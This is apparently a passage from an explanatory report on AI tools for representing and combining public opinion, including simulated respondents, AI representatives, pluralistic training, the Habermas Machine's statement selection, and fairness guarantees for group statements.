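The overall figure of 40% in favour means very little, because a different mix of wordings would have changed it. Adding more models doesn't solve this, since they may share the same leanings. Opinion fuzzing can show how easily an answer changes and which considerations affect it, but it can't show how many people hold each view.

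Some evidence suggests that assigned perspectives broaden the range of answers. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models writing reviews as different people covered more of the topics raised by human reviewers than models relying on temperature for variety did. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics this way. All the models did considerably worse at covering the reviewers' perspectives on those topics.

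Jang and colleagues also had their fictional Koreans debate in groups of six. Over three rounds, the number of distinct reasons they gave nearly doubled, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using such debates to find arguments, though they had no data on whether real Koreans would give the same reasons.

### AI representatives of real people

An AI representative speaks for one person. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used data from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion and criticised a draft group statement, which an AI mediator then revised. The researchers trained models to write the criticism that a given person would have written, based on that person's opinion and the draft.

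By their definition, a good representative leads to a final statement that the person would value just as much as one based on their own criticism, even if the representative words the criticism differently. To test this, they replaced real criticisms with the models' versions, had the mediator revise the statement again, and compared the results. With trained representatives, predicted approval fell little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in the group, while untrained models did clearly worse.

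The approval scores came from another model, not from the participants. Each person had already written an opinion on the question, so the representative took over only the second step. Jarrett and colleagues intend the method for simulating and improving group procedures, and don't recommend replacing people in real decisions.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that gives AI representatives a larger role. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join debates and write opinions from those notes without consulting the user, though the user can ask for an interview on the topic first.

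Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. The average was 0.745 for opinions written from notes alone and 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing the information it had about its users. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose to be interviewed may have been unusual.

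Users can correct an opinion at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted one through the site's own agents ever did. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the small number of corrections isn't evidence that the opinions are accurate.

Representatives based only on basic facts about a person do badly. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people polled in 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the real people who took a side, 57% wanted to resume, but the share among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. It seems safest to let a representative draft an opinion after an interview with the person on the topic, and to count the opinion only once the person has approved it.

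### Noise in people's own answers

Asking people directly avoids these problems, but their answers can be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied the kind of ratings that companies use to train chatbots. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

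Such inconsistency can change the majority opinion. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Those more consistent than the median gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed whether the majority considered a request harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce better models.

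Asking again can still help to separate a minority view from a careless answer, because somebody with a settled view should usually give the same answer twice. This check can miss people who misunderstand the question the same way both times. People who change their answer about the voting age may be undecided. Dropping them would make the public look more certain than it is, so it is better to report them as a separate group.

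### Four forms of output

The best form for the result depends on what the reader needs it for. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can reflect differing views:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
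- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

A single shared statement is a fourth option. Here is what each might look like for the voting age, with invented survey figures:

| Form | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Some people favour votes at 16 because sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax. Others think most people that age lack the maturity to vote. A third group would try it in local elections first. |
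| Stated perspective | From the perspective of someone who thinks taxpayers should have a vote: yes, because many sixteen-year-olds pay tax. |
| Population's distribution | In a survey of the town's adults, 58% opposed votes at 16, 32% supported them and 10% were undecided. |
| Shared statement | Sixteen-year-olds should have more say in decisions that affect them, and schools should prepare them to vote. |

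A range of views suits someone who is still making up their mind. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to judge which answers meet that definition, and doing so carelessly can create false balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can seem more pluralistic just by listing more views, including ones that nobody supports. Stating how much support each view has would reduce both problems.

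Asking a model to answer from a stated perspective is useful for preparing for a debate or understanding an opponent. The output should include the name of that perspective, or a reader may mistake it for the model's general answer. A broad label such as "a young person" invites stereotypes, so it is usually better to give the model a specific reason or value.

A distribution of answers is useful to a council that wants to know how divided its town is. The population must be specified, because the town's adults and its sixteen-year-olds may answer very differently. Sorensen and colleagues' definition is based on how often a model gives each answer, so someone who asks once sees only one opinion. A table of percentages is more informative for most readers.

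A shared statement makes sense when a group has to act together, and the next section explains how to produce one. Its main risk is vagueness. On Habermolt, the statements that best represented the participants scored 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on, depending on which AI model judged them. Prompting for specific proposals raised the scores to between 2.9 and 3.9. These specific statements were far less representative according to one judge, but only slightly less according to the other.

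### Training a model to present a range of views

For a question with no single correct answer, such as what the voting age should be, a list of reasonable views can serve as a partial answer key. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used such lists to train small models to present several views without a special prompt. They started with everyday situations and views on them that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They then removed duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct views.

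The model first learned from examples to list its views and then summarise them. In the reinforcement learning stage, it wrote several responses to each situation, and a program scored each one on three things:

- *Coverage*, worth up to 1.5 points, depends on the share of the reference views that the response includes.
- *Uniqueness*, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of the listed views that are distinct from one another.
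- *Format*, worth up to 0.2, rewards a consistent layout.

Suppose there are five reference views on the voting age and a response lists six. Three of those six match different reference views, and two of the six are equivalent, so coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 5/6. As in AggLM's training, the update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The program lets each listed view match only one reference view, so that a vague sentence such as "fairness matters" can't count as several views. Without this rule, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on situations with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

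The uniqueness reward mainly kept responses short. When the researchers removed it, the model wrote longer and longer responses without covering more views. Giving it the same weight as coverage was worse and reduced the score to 43.7.

The table shows results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers' own test scores how strongly a response implies the reference views, from 0 to 100. OP-Bench, a separate benchmark, scores coverage of people's views from 0 to 1.

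| Model | Researchers' own test | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with a prompt asking for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, without such a prompt | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, with a prompt asking for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Without either the training or the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 21.0 on the researchers' own test. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on that test, but the test came from the same collection as the training data, so part of the gain may come from learning that collection's style. On OP-Bench, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 kept a small lead, although training brought the much smaller model close to its level.

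A response can score highly even if it includes a view that nobody holds. The reward has no penalty for views that match none of the references, so the model can add a distinct but unsupported view without losing points. The reference lists also don't show how many people hold each view, so a developer who wanted the model to report levels of support would have to add survey data.

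## Training a model to write a statement for a group

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models to write shared statements that a group's members tend to approve of. Their best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by giving each other reasons. One question they gave it was whether to lower the voting age to 16.

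The method has six steps:

1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes several candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how much each member would approve of each candidate.
4. A *selection rule* turns the individual predictions into one choice.
5. The members read the chosen statement and write critiques of it.
6. The language model writes revised candidates that take account of the critiques, and the group again ends up with one.

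### Questions, groups and opinions

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that stopped after step 4. The researchers wrote 152 questions about British public policy and used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate more in the same style. They removed any that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory replies, which left 2,922. They set aside 302 of these, on separate topics, to test the trained system on unfamiliar subjects.

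In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups. Before writing an opinion, each person rated a plain position such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". The ratings showed how divided each group was.

In one round on speed limits, one person wanted lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement. Another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement described current limits as appropriate but recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. It therefore included one of the second person's reasons but left out their call for lower limits.

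### Training the two models

The *generator*, the model that writes the candidates, was at first Chinchilla with a prompt. Participants rated each of its statements from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it. Bakker and colleagues then trained the generator on the statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the generator would keep proposing a range of positions.

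The reward model started as another copy of Chinchilla, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement as input, while the generator takes the whole group's opinions. Each participant rated six statements, which gave 15 pairs. The researchers dropped ties and the ratings of people who were inconsistent when they rated the same statements again. They then trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the person preferred.

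The Habermas Machine's reward model learned in much the same way, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{person prefers } s \text{ to } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_s - r_t)}}$$

Here r is the score the reward model gives a statement for that person. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable.

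These predictions depend only on the differences between one person's scores, so adding ten points to all of that person's scores wouldn't change them. No training pair compares one person's approval with another's, so the training data can't show whether a high score means the same thing for different people.

The reward model also needs examples of statements that leave somebody out. Bakker and colleagues therefore withheld up to two opinions from the generator when it wrote some of the candidates, without telling the participants. They ran the cycle of writing, rating and training twice, using data from 1,524 people.

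### How people rated the statements

In the tests, the trained generator wrote 16 candidate statements, and the system returned the one with the highest average predicted approval. Participants preferred these statements to those of a prompted but untrained Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. The researchers also compared the statements with opinions written by other group members, and the table shows how often participants rated the system's statements higher.

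| Comparison | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best-rated statement against best-rated opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

This comparison is fairly easy for the system because the people who wrote the opinions weren't trying to speak for the group. Its results on questions that divided the group are more informative. About half the questions did, and in 40.8% of those rounds at least one of the system's statements got some degree of agreement from everyone.

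### Choosing one statement

Suppose that the generator has written three statements about the voting age. Statement A calls for votes at 16 in all elections, B asks for young people to have more say, and C proposes a trial in local elections. Here are invented approval scores for five people:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
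| Person 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the statement with the highest average score gives C, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score gives B. A third rule compares the statements in pairs by counting how many people prefer each one. This rule picks A, which beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

The average rule treats a point of approval as worth the same whoever gives it, so a large gain for some people can make up for a loss to others. The lowest-score rule, which economists associate with John Rawls, depends only on the score of the least satisfied person. It picks B even though three of the five people would much rather have either of the other statements. Pairwise majority uses only each person's ranking of the statements, so it picks A even though two people gave A the lowest possible score.

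Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers the average, the lowest score and everything in between:

$$W_\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here u is a person's predicted approval, n is the number of people, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it gives the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows, low scores matter more, until only the lowest counts. In the example, C still wins at α = 1, by 4.44 to 4.37 for B, but B wins at α = 2, by 4.35 to 4.00 for C. Data cannot settle which α is right, because the choice depends on how much a group should sacrifice to avoid leaving somebody very unhappy.

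In the 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable change in either the average or the lowest rating when they switched between rules. Perhaps the 16 candidates rarely differed as sharply as A, B and C do here.

### Comparing people's scores, and exaggeration

Suppose Person 1 is a strict rater who takes three points off every score, so their scores for A, B and C become 4, 1 and 3. The average rule still picks C, because all three totals fall by the same amount. But the lowest score for B is now 1, so the lowest-score rule switches to C. The lowest-score rule requires one person's 4 to mean the same as another's, while the average rule only requires a one-point difference to mean the same for everyone.

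Even under that weaker assumption, people can change the result by misreporting their ratings. Person 1 likes A best and can get it under the average rule by rating A, B and C as 7, 3 and 4 instead of 7, 4 and 6. The averages become 4.6 for A, 4.2 for B and 4.4 for C, so A wins. Person 4 could likewise get B by reporting 1, 7 and 3. Under the lowest-score rule, Person 1 can block B by giving it a 1.

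Neither exaggeration changes how the person ranks the three statements, so neither would affect a pairwise majority. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer rankings, along with the difficulty of comparing how strongly different people feel.

People can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking. In step 3, the reward model infers people's preferences from what they wrote, not from scores or rankings they enter. Someone could still exaggerate by writing a more extreme opinion, and this could also change the predicted ranking. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions, and they call for tests in which people try to manipulate it.

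### The Schulze method

Pairwise majority gives a clear result when one statement beats all the others, as A does above. But majorities can also go round in a circle, as they did with the three authors who ranked tennis players by height. Suppose nine people rank statements P, Q and R:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 3 | R, P, Q |
| 2 | Q, R, P |

P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The *Schulze method*, which the Habermas Machine uses, resolves such circles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from P to Q to R has victories of 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. R beats P directly with only 5 votes, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, because P beats Q directly with 7 votes and the chain from Q to R to P has a strength of 5. P therefore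 wins. In effect, the method overrules the narrowest of the three majorities. If one statement beats every other, the method always picks it, so in the five-person example it picks A.

The Schulze method also handles near-copies well, which a language model can easily produce when it answers the same prompt 16 times. Suppose four people out of seven favour a trial in local elections and three want to keep the voting age at 18. If the generator words the trial proposal in two slightly different ways, a vote on first choices might split 2, 2 and 3, and the minority position would win. Under the Schulze method, each version of the proposal beats the alternative by 4 to 3, so one of them wins.

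### Critiques and revision

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added the last two steps and called the result the Habermas Machine. The training data came from 2,473 people. The generator had 70 billion parameters and the reward model had 1.4 billion.

People worked in groups of up to five, spending about 15 minutes on each question. They had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The system then wrote 16 candidate statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used the Schulze method to pick a winner. It repeated this process to produce a shortlist of several winners. The participants ranked these themselves, and the Schulze method picked the group's choice from their rankings. After the participants wrote critiques, the generator used the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques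 to write revised statements, and the group voted again.

One experiment compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the other five. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

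The machine's lead over amateur mediators was modest, and the experiment did not include the critique stage. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's speed may matter more in practice, since it wrote a statement in seconds while the mediators needed several minutes.

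Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it for longer, so the researchers tested this with 245 new people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system ignored them when it wrote some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

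The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of people on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison set, people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and they stayed as divided as before.

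The convergence may come from mediation itself, whether by a person or a machine. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement had won. Convergence isn't necessarily an improvement, because the system does no fact-checking and a group can converge on a mistake.

The method also worked in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who approved of its statements about as much as the other participants had. The next section covers how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions.

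### Which part of the training helps most

Tessler and colleagues also tested versions of the Habermas Machine with parts removed. In their 2026 paper, they report that the simulated election (the reward model and selection rule together) contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

In the earlier experiments by Bakker and colleagues, by contrast, training the generator appeared to matter more than selection. In their statistical model of agreement ratings, training on high-quality statements had an estimated effect of 0.40, compared with 0.12 for adding the selection step. The two papers' systems differ, and part of the generator's gain may have come from selection, because the statements it learned from in the second round had already won a simulated election. Both papers support including the selection step, but its share of the gain is uncertain.

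In 2024, the DeepMind researchers compared their system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, and found evidence that their own did better. Tessler and colleagues later wrote that the small reward model predicted people's preferences better than the large model because it had trained on data collected for this purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now long out of date, so a current model might do better without special training. Anyone building a similar system from ordinary chatbots should first check the predicted rankings against some made by real people.

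The predictions also depend on how much people write. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a test in which 42 people wrote opinions on abortion and rated five statements. A Llama model's scores matched their ratings better when its input included more of each opinion. This was a small test of a different scoring method, but it suggests that the simulated election may predict votes less accurately for people who write one short sentence than for people who write a full paragraph.

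### Is agreement the right aim?

Many political theorists value deliberation because people have to explain their positions to each other and may change their minds. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine removes this exchange, because participants write and rate in private and never answer one another. He also argues that the design misreads Habermas, who thought people should enter a discussion willing to reach agreement but considered full consensus unattainable. On this view, discovering that two positions are irreconcilable can be a good result, although it would be a failure for a machine built to produce agreement.

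Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a machine generates and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. The organisation DemocracyNext makes a related distinction between AI that points out perspectives a group has overlooked and "consensus generators" that combine views without people meeting.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. Their 2026 paper gives the example of a statement that lists what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which could serve as the agenda for a later discussion or vote. On the voting age, such a statement might read, "We agree that young people should have more say, but we disagree about whether that should include a vote at 16."

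This reply is convincing about what the method *can* produce. But the reward model predicts approval, so a statement that mentions the dispute is chosen only if people are predicted to like it more than a smoother one that leaves it out. An organiser who wants disagreements on record could require every candidate statement to name at least one. The system also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the 2022 results on divided questions show. Publishing the approval ratings with the statement would show when a group had failed to agree.

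Palomo Hernández's criticism that the method defines fairness as maximising average approval applies only to the earlier system, because the Habermas Machine uses rankings. His point about private participation applies to both. When people write alone, nobody can dominate the conversation and they may be franker, but they have less chance to build trust.

How much the objection matters depends on how people use the statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare such statements to a compass, which helps a group find its direction without prescribing a route. They see value in using the statements to discover common ground but warn against using them to make binding decisions. Tessler and colleagues likewise describe the statements as proposals that people can revise or reject.

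Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) make this distinction more precise with a scale in *Democratic AI is Possible*. At level 1, a democratic process only informs whoever holds power. At level 2, its decision takes effect unless those in power amend or veto it under rules set in advance, and at level 3 its decision is binding. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale is risky if the process is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate. A town council could reasonably use a group statement on the voting age at level 1, but the evidence so far is too limited to justify level 3.

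### Does approval show that a statement is faithful?

People can approve of a statement because it is well written or too vague to dispute, even if it leaves out what they said. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which also received high ratings for quality. In the later comparison, 155 outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions.

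People whose opinions were withheld from the generator agreed with its statements less than people whose opinions were included, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. Both groups rated the statements' quality about the same. This is the best evidence that the statements responded to what particular people wrote and weren't just generally appealing.

But a gap of half a point is small. Somebody whose opinion played no part in the statement would often still approve of it, perhaps because other members had said something similar. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence that the statement includes their view. For example, the person who wanted lower speed limits might have approved of a statement that mentioned pollution but not lower limits.

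The technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra points out in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that approval of a statement doesn't show whether participants came to respect or understand one another. The 2024 experiments did not measure this. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe a machine is neutral. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually said they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

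### Can people trace their contribution?

Readers of the final statement can't tell which opinions led to which sentence. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that people need to be able to trace how a system has represented them and challenge the result. Participants can object during the critique stage, but it doesn't show them how the model used what they wrote.

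Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of the statement to the contributions it came from. A program would first look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause. It would then remove a contribution and generate the clause again to see whether it changed. A participant might be shown that a clause probably came from contributions 47 and 92, with a measure of confidence. Each participant could flag up to three clauses per round as misrepresenting what they wrote.

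Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing and has no results yet. Removing contributions one at a time is a more direct test of influence than measuring similarity, because two people may say similar things when only one of them influenced the text. But if five people make the same point, removing any one person's contribution may change nothing, and the test could wrongly indicate that none of them mattered.

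Tracing becomes more important as groups grow, since nobody can easily check a statement against a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The experiments used groups of no more than five, so it is unknown whether this would work. A minority of 20%, spread evenly, would have only two people at each table, so its point might be left out of every table's statement.

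### Related tests and uses in 2025 and 2026

Habermolt, the public website where AI agents represent their users, applies the Schulze method to the agents' rankings of group statements. Low and colleagues developed it because AI mediators save work for the organiser but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The agents do much of that work for participants, but they also replace the direct human vote that decided between statements in the Habermas Machine experiments. Tessler and colleagues point to early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

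Other AI mediators join a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and the average score for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. The facilitator guided the discussion and did not write a statement for approval, so the study didn't test the Habermas Machine's method, but it does show that adding an AI mediator won't necessarily make people feel better represented.

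Some people may not want to take part in a discussion that uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read about a discussion run with either AI or human help. Those who read about AI were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. According to Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiment had 1,850 participants, all in Germany, and did not test the output of any real system. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and still tended to approve of them. Reluctance may therefore affect who joins more than how they rate the result, which is still a serious problem because a statement can't reflect the opinions of people who stay away.

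## Checking whether a combined opinion is fair

People sometimes approve of a group statement that leaves out what they said, so approval alone can't show that the statement is fair. Researchers have also tried designing methods that provably treat groups fairly and auditing the finished text, but both approaches depend on how "fair" is defined.

### Three meanings of fair

Suppose that seven of ten residents oppose votes at 16 and three support them. A fair group statement could mean any of these:

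- *Proportional influence*: each group affects the result in proportion to its numbers, so the three supporters have 30% of the influence.
- *Protection of the worst-served person*: the person whom the statement represents least well is still represented as well as possible.
- *Equal accuracy*: the system understands and reports each group's views equally well. It fails if it gives the opponents' reasons correctly but garbles the supporters' reasons.

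Giving people proportional influence can conflict with protecting the worst-served person. Suppose seven people answer a question with a firm no, scored 0, and three with a firm yes, scored 1. Proportional influence puts the combined statement at 0.3, which is 0.3 away from each opponent but 0.7 away from each supporter. Protecting the worst-served person puts it at 0.5, which gives the three supporters as much influence as the seven opponents. Neither position shows whether the system interpreted anyone's reasons correctly.

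### A slate of statements in proportion to numbers

A group can avoid some of this conflict by publishing several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to turn a large set of written opinions into a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. If n people share k statements, each statement stands for n/k people. A slate has *balanced justified representation* if it doesn't leave out any like-minded group of at least that size.

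To make this exact, let u<sub>i</sub>(a) be how well statement a captures person i's view, and let ω(i) be the statement on the slate that stands for person i. The slate fails if there is a group S, a statement a and a level θ such that

$$|S| \geq \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(a) \geq \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

In other words, the group is large enough to deserve a statement, and some statement would suit every member to at least level θ, but each member has one that suits them less than that.

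With ten residents and five statements, each statement represents two people. If all five statements oppose votes at 16, the slate fails because the three supporters are numerous enough to deserve a statement. Replacing one opposing statement with a supportive one fixes this. The new statement represents two of the supporters, and the one remaining is not enough to require another. The property therefore protects groups, but an individual can still be poorly represented.

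Fish and colleagues build the slate in rounds:

1. Find the statement that works best for some n/k of the remaining people, judged by the least satisfied of them.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the n/k people who like it most.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until there are k statements.

The method ensures that at least one member of any group that deserves a statement reaches level θ. At the start of the first round that sets aside someone from the group, the whole group is still available, so the statement it wanted would satisfy n/k people to level θ. The method chooses a statement at least as good by that measure, so everyone it sets aside in that round reaches θ, including the group's member.

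The argument depends on a model that can write the best possible statement for any set of people and predict perfectly how each person would rate it. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came to this, using 100 US residents' opinions on abortion. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale. When two true ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was bad at identifying which people could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a separate program to group similar people and asked GPT-4o to write a statement for each group.

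The resulting slate did well despite these errors. A new sample of 100 US residents rated its five statements, and the researchers matched each statement to 20 people. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Matching people to one of five statements is easier than finding a single statement for everyone, but the raters were not the people whose opinions had gone into the slate.

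Large groups raise another problem, because a model can read only so much text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if a model can read only 16 of 100 opinions at a time, no method can guarantee a fair slate of five for every possible set of opinions. But if opinions follow some pattern, such as varying mainly from religious to secular and from left to right, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't have to grow with the population.

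### Limited space and imperfect predictions

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. Suppose nine of ten people oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, one supports it, and the slate can have 100 words. One ten-word statement for each side would make opinion look evenly split. Under the new property, each person accounts for ten words, so the nine opponents' view gets 90 words and the supporter's view gets ten.

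The follow-up also allows for mistakes. If B is the word limit and c(a) is the length of statement a, the relaxed property rules out only groups for which

$$|S| \geq d\left\lceil \frac{c(a)\,n}{B} \right\rceil, \qquad u_i(a) \geq \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta - b \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

With perfect predictions, d is 1 and b is 0. As predictions get worse, d and b rise, so a group must be larger and worse served before it has a valid complaint. For example, if d is 2 and b is 1, a group needs twice the usual number of members, and all of them must fall more than one level short.

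The proof depends on the *largest* error in any predicted rating. In the abortion experiment, the *average* error was already almost one level, so the guarantee could be weak in practice. PROSE, the system that Boehmer and colleagues built, still beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality in tests with drug reviews and proposals for improving a city.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

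A slate doesn't help a group that needs one shared text. The Habermas Machine chooses its text by the Schulze method. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor way to find common ground, because even a slight majority can override everybody else. They prefer the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin that lets each subgroup block the statements it likes least, with larger subgroups able to block more.

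A group T blocks statement a if everyone in T prefers a set of other statements S to it, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Here μ(S) is the share of the generator's output that falls in S, and ε is a tolerance, which may be zero. With no tolerance, a group with 30% of the people must all agree that more than 70% of the candidates are better than a in order to block a. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no group can block.

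The previous section had three statements on the voting age: votes at 16 in all elections (A), more say for young people (B) and a trial in local elections (C). Three people ranked them A, C, B and two ranked them B, C, A. If the generator produces all three equally often, the vetoes work out like this:

| Statement | Possible objectors | Share of candidates they must prefer | Share they do prefer | Result |
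|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two who rank it last | More than 60% | 67% (B and C) | Blocked |
| B | The three who rank it last | More than 40% | 67% (A and C) | Blocked |
| C | The two who prefer B | More than 60% | 33% (B) | Not blocked |
| C | The three who prefer A | More than 40% | 33% (A) | Not blocked |

Only the local trial survives. The Schulze method picks A, which two of the five people rank last.

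To find such a statement in a large population, Chooi and colleagues draw many candidates at random. They then ask randomly chosen people, one at a time, to strike out the remaining candidate they like least, until only one is left. With only three candidates, two people would each strike out one. One person from each side would strike out A and B and leave C, but two people from the same side would leave their own favourite. Larger samples make the second outcome unlikely.

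The number of candidates needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be very large. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 candidates and almost as many vetoes. That is the worst case, and far fewer were enough in the simulations, which used 100 fictional voters and 100 statements per topic. Each voting rule used only 20 of each. The score was the smallest tolerance at which no group among all 100 voters could block the chosen statement, so lower is better. On abortion, a rule based on vetoes averaged 0.001, the Schulze method 0.011 and a random choice 0.061. Picking the statement with the most first choices averaged 0.087, which is worse than random.

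The Schulze method therefore did worse than the veto by only about one percentage point of the voters. But GPT-5 mini simulated all the voters. As an earlier section showed, simulated people tend to be too alike, so real minorities might have more to object to.

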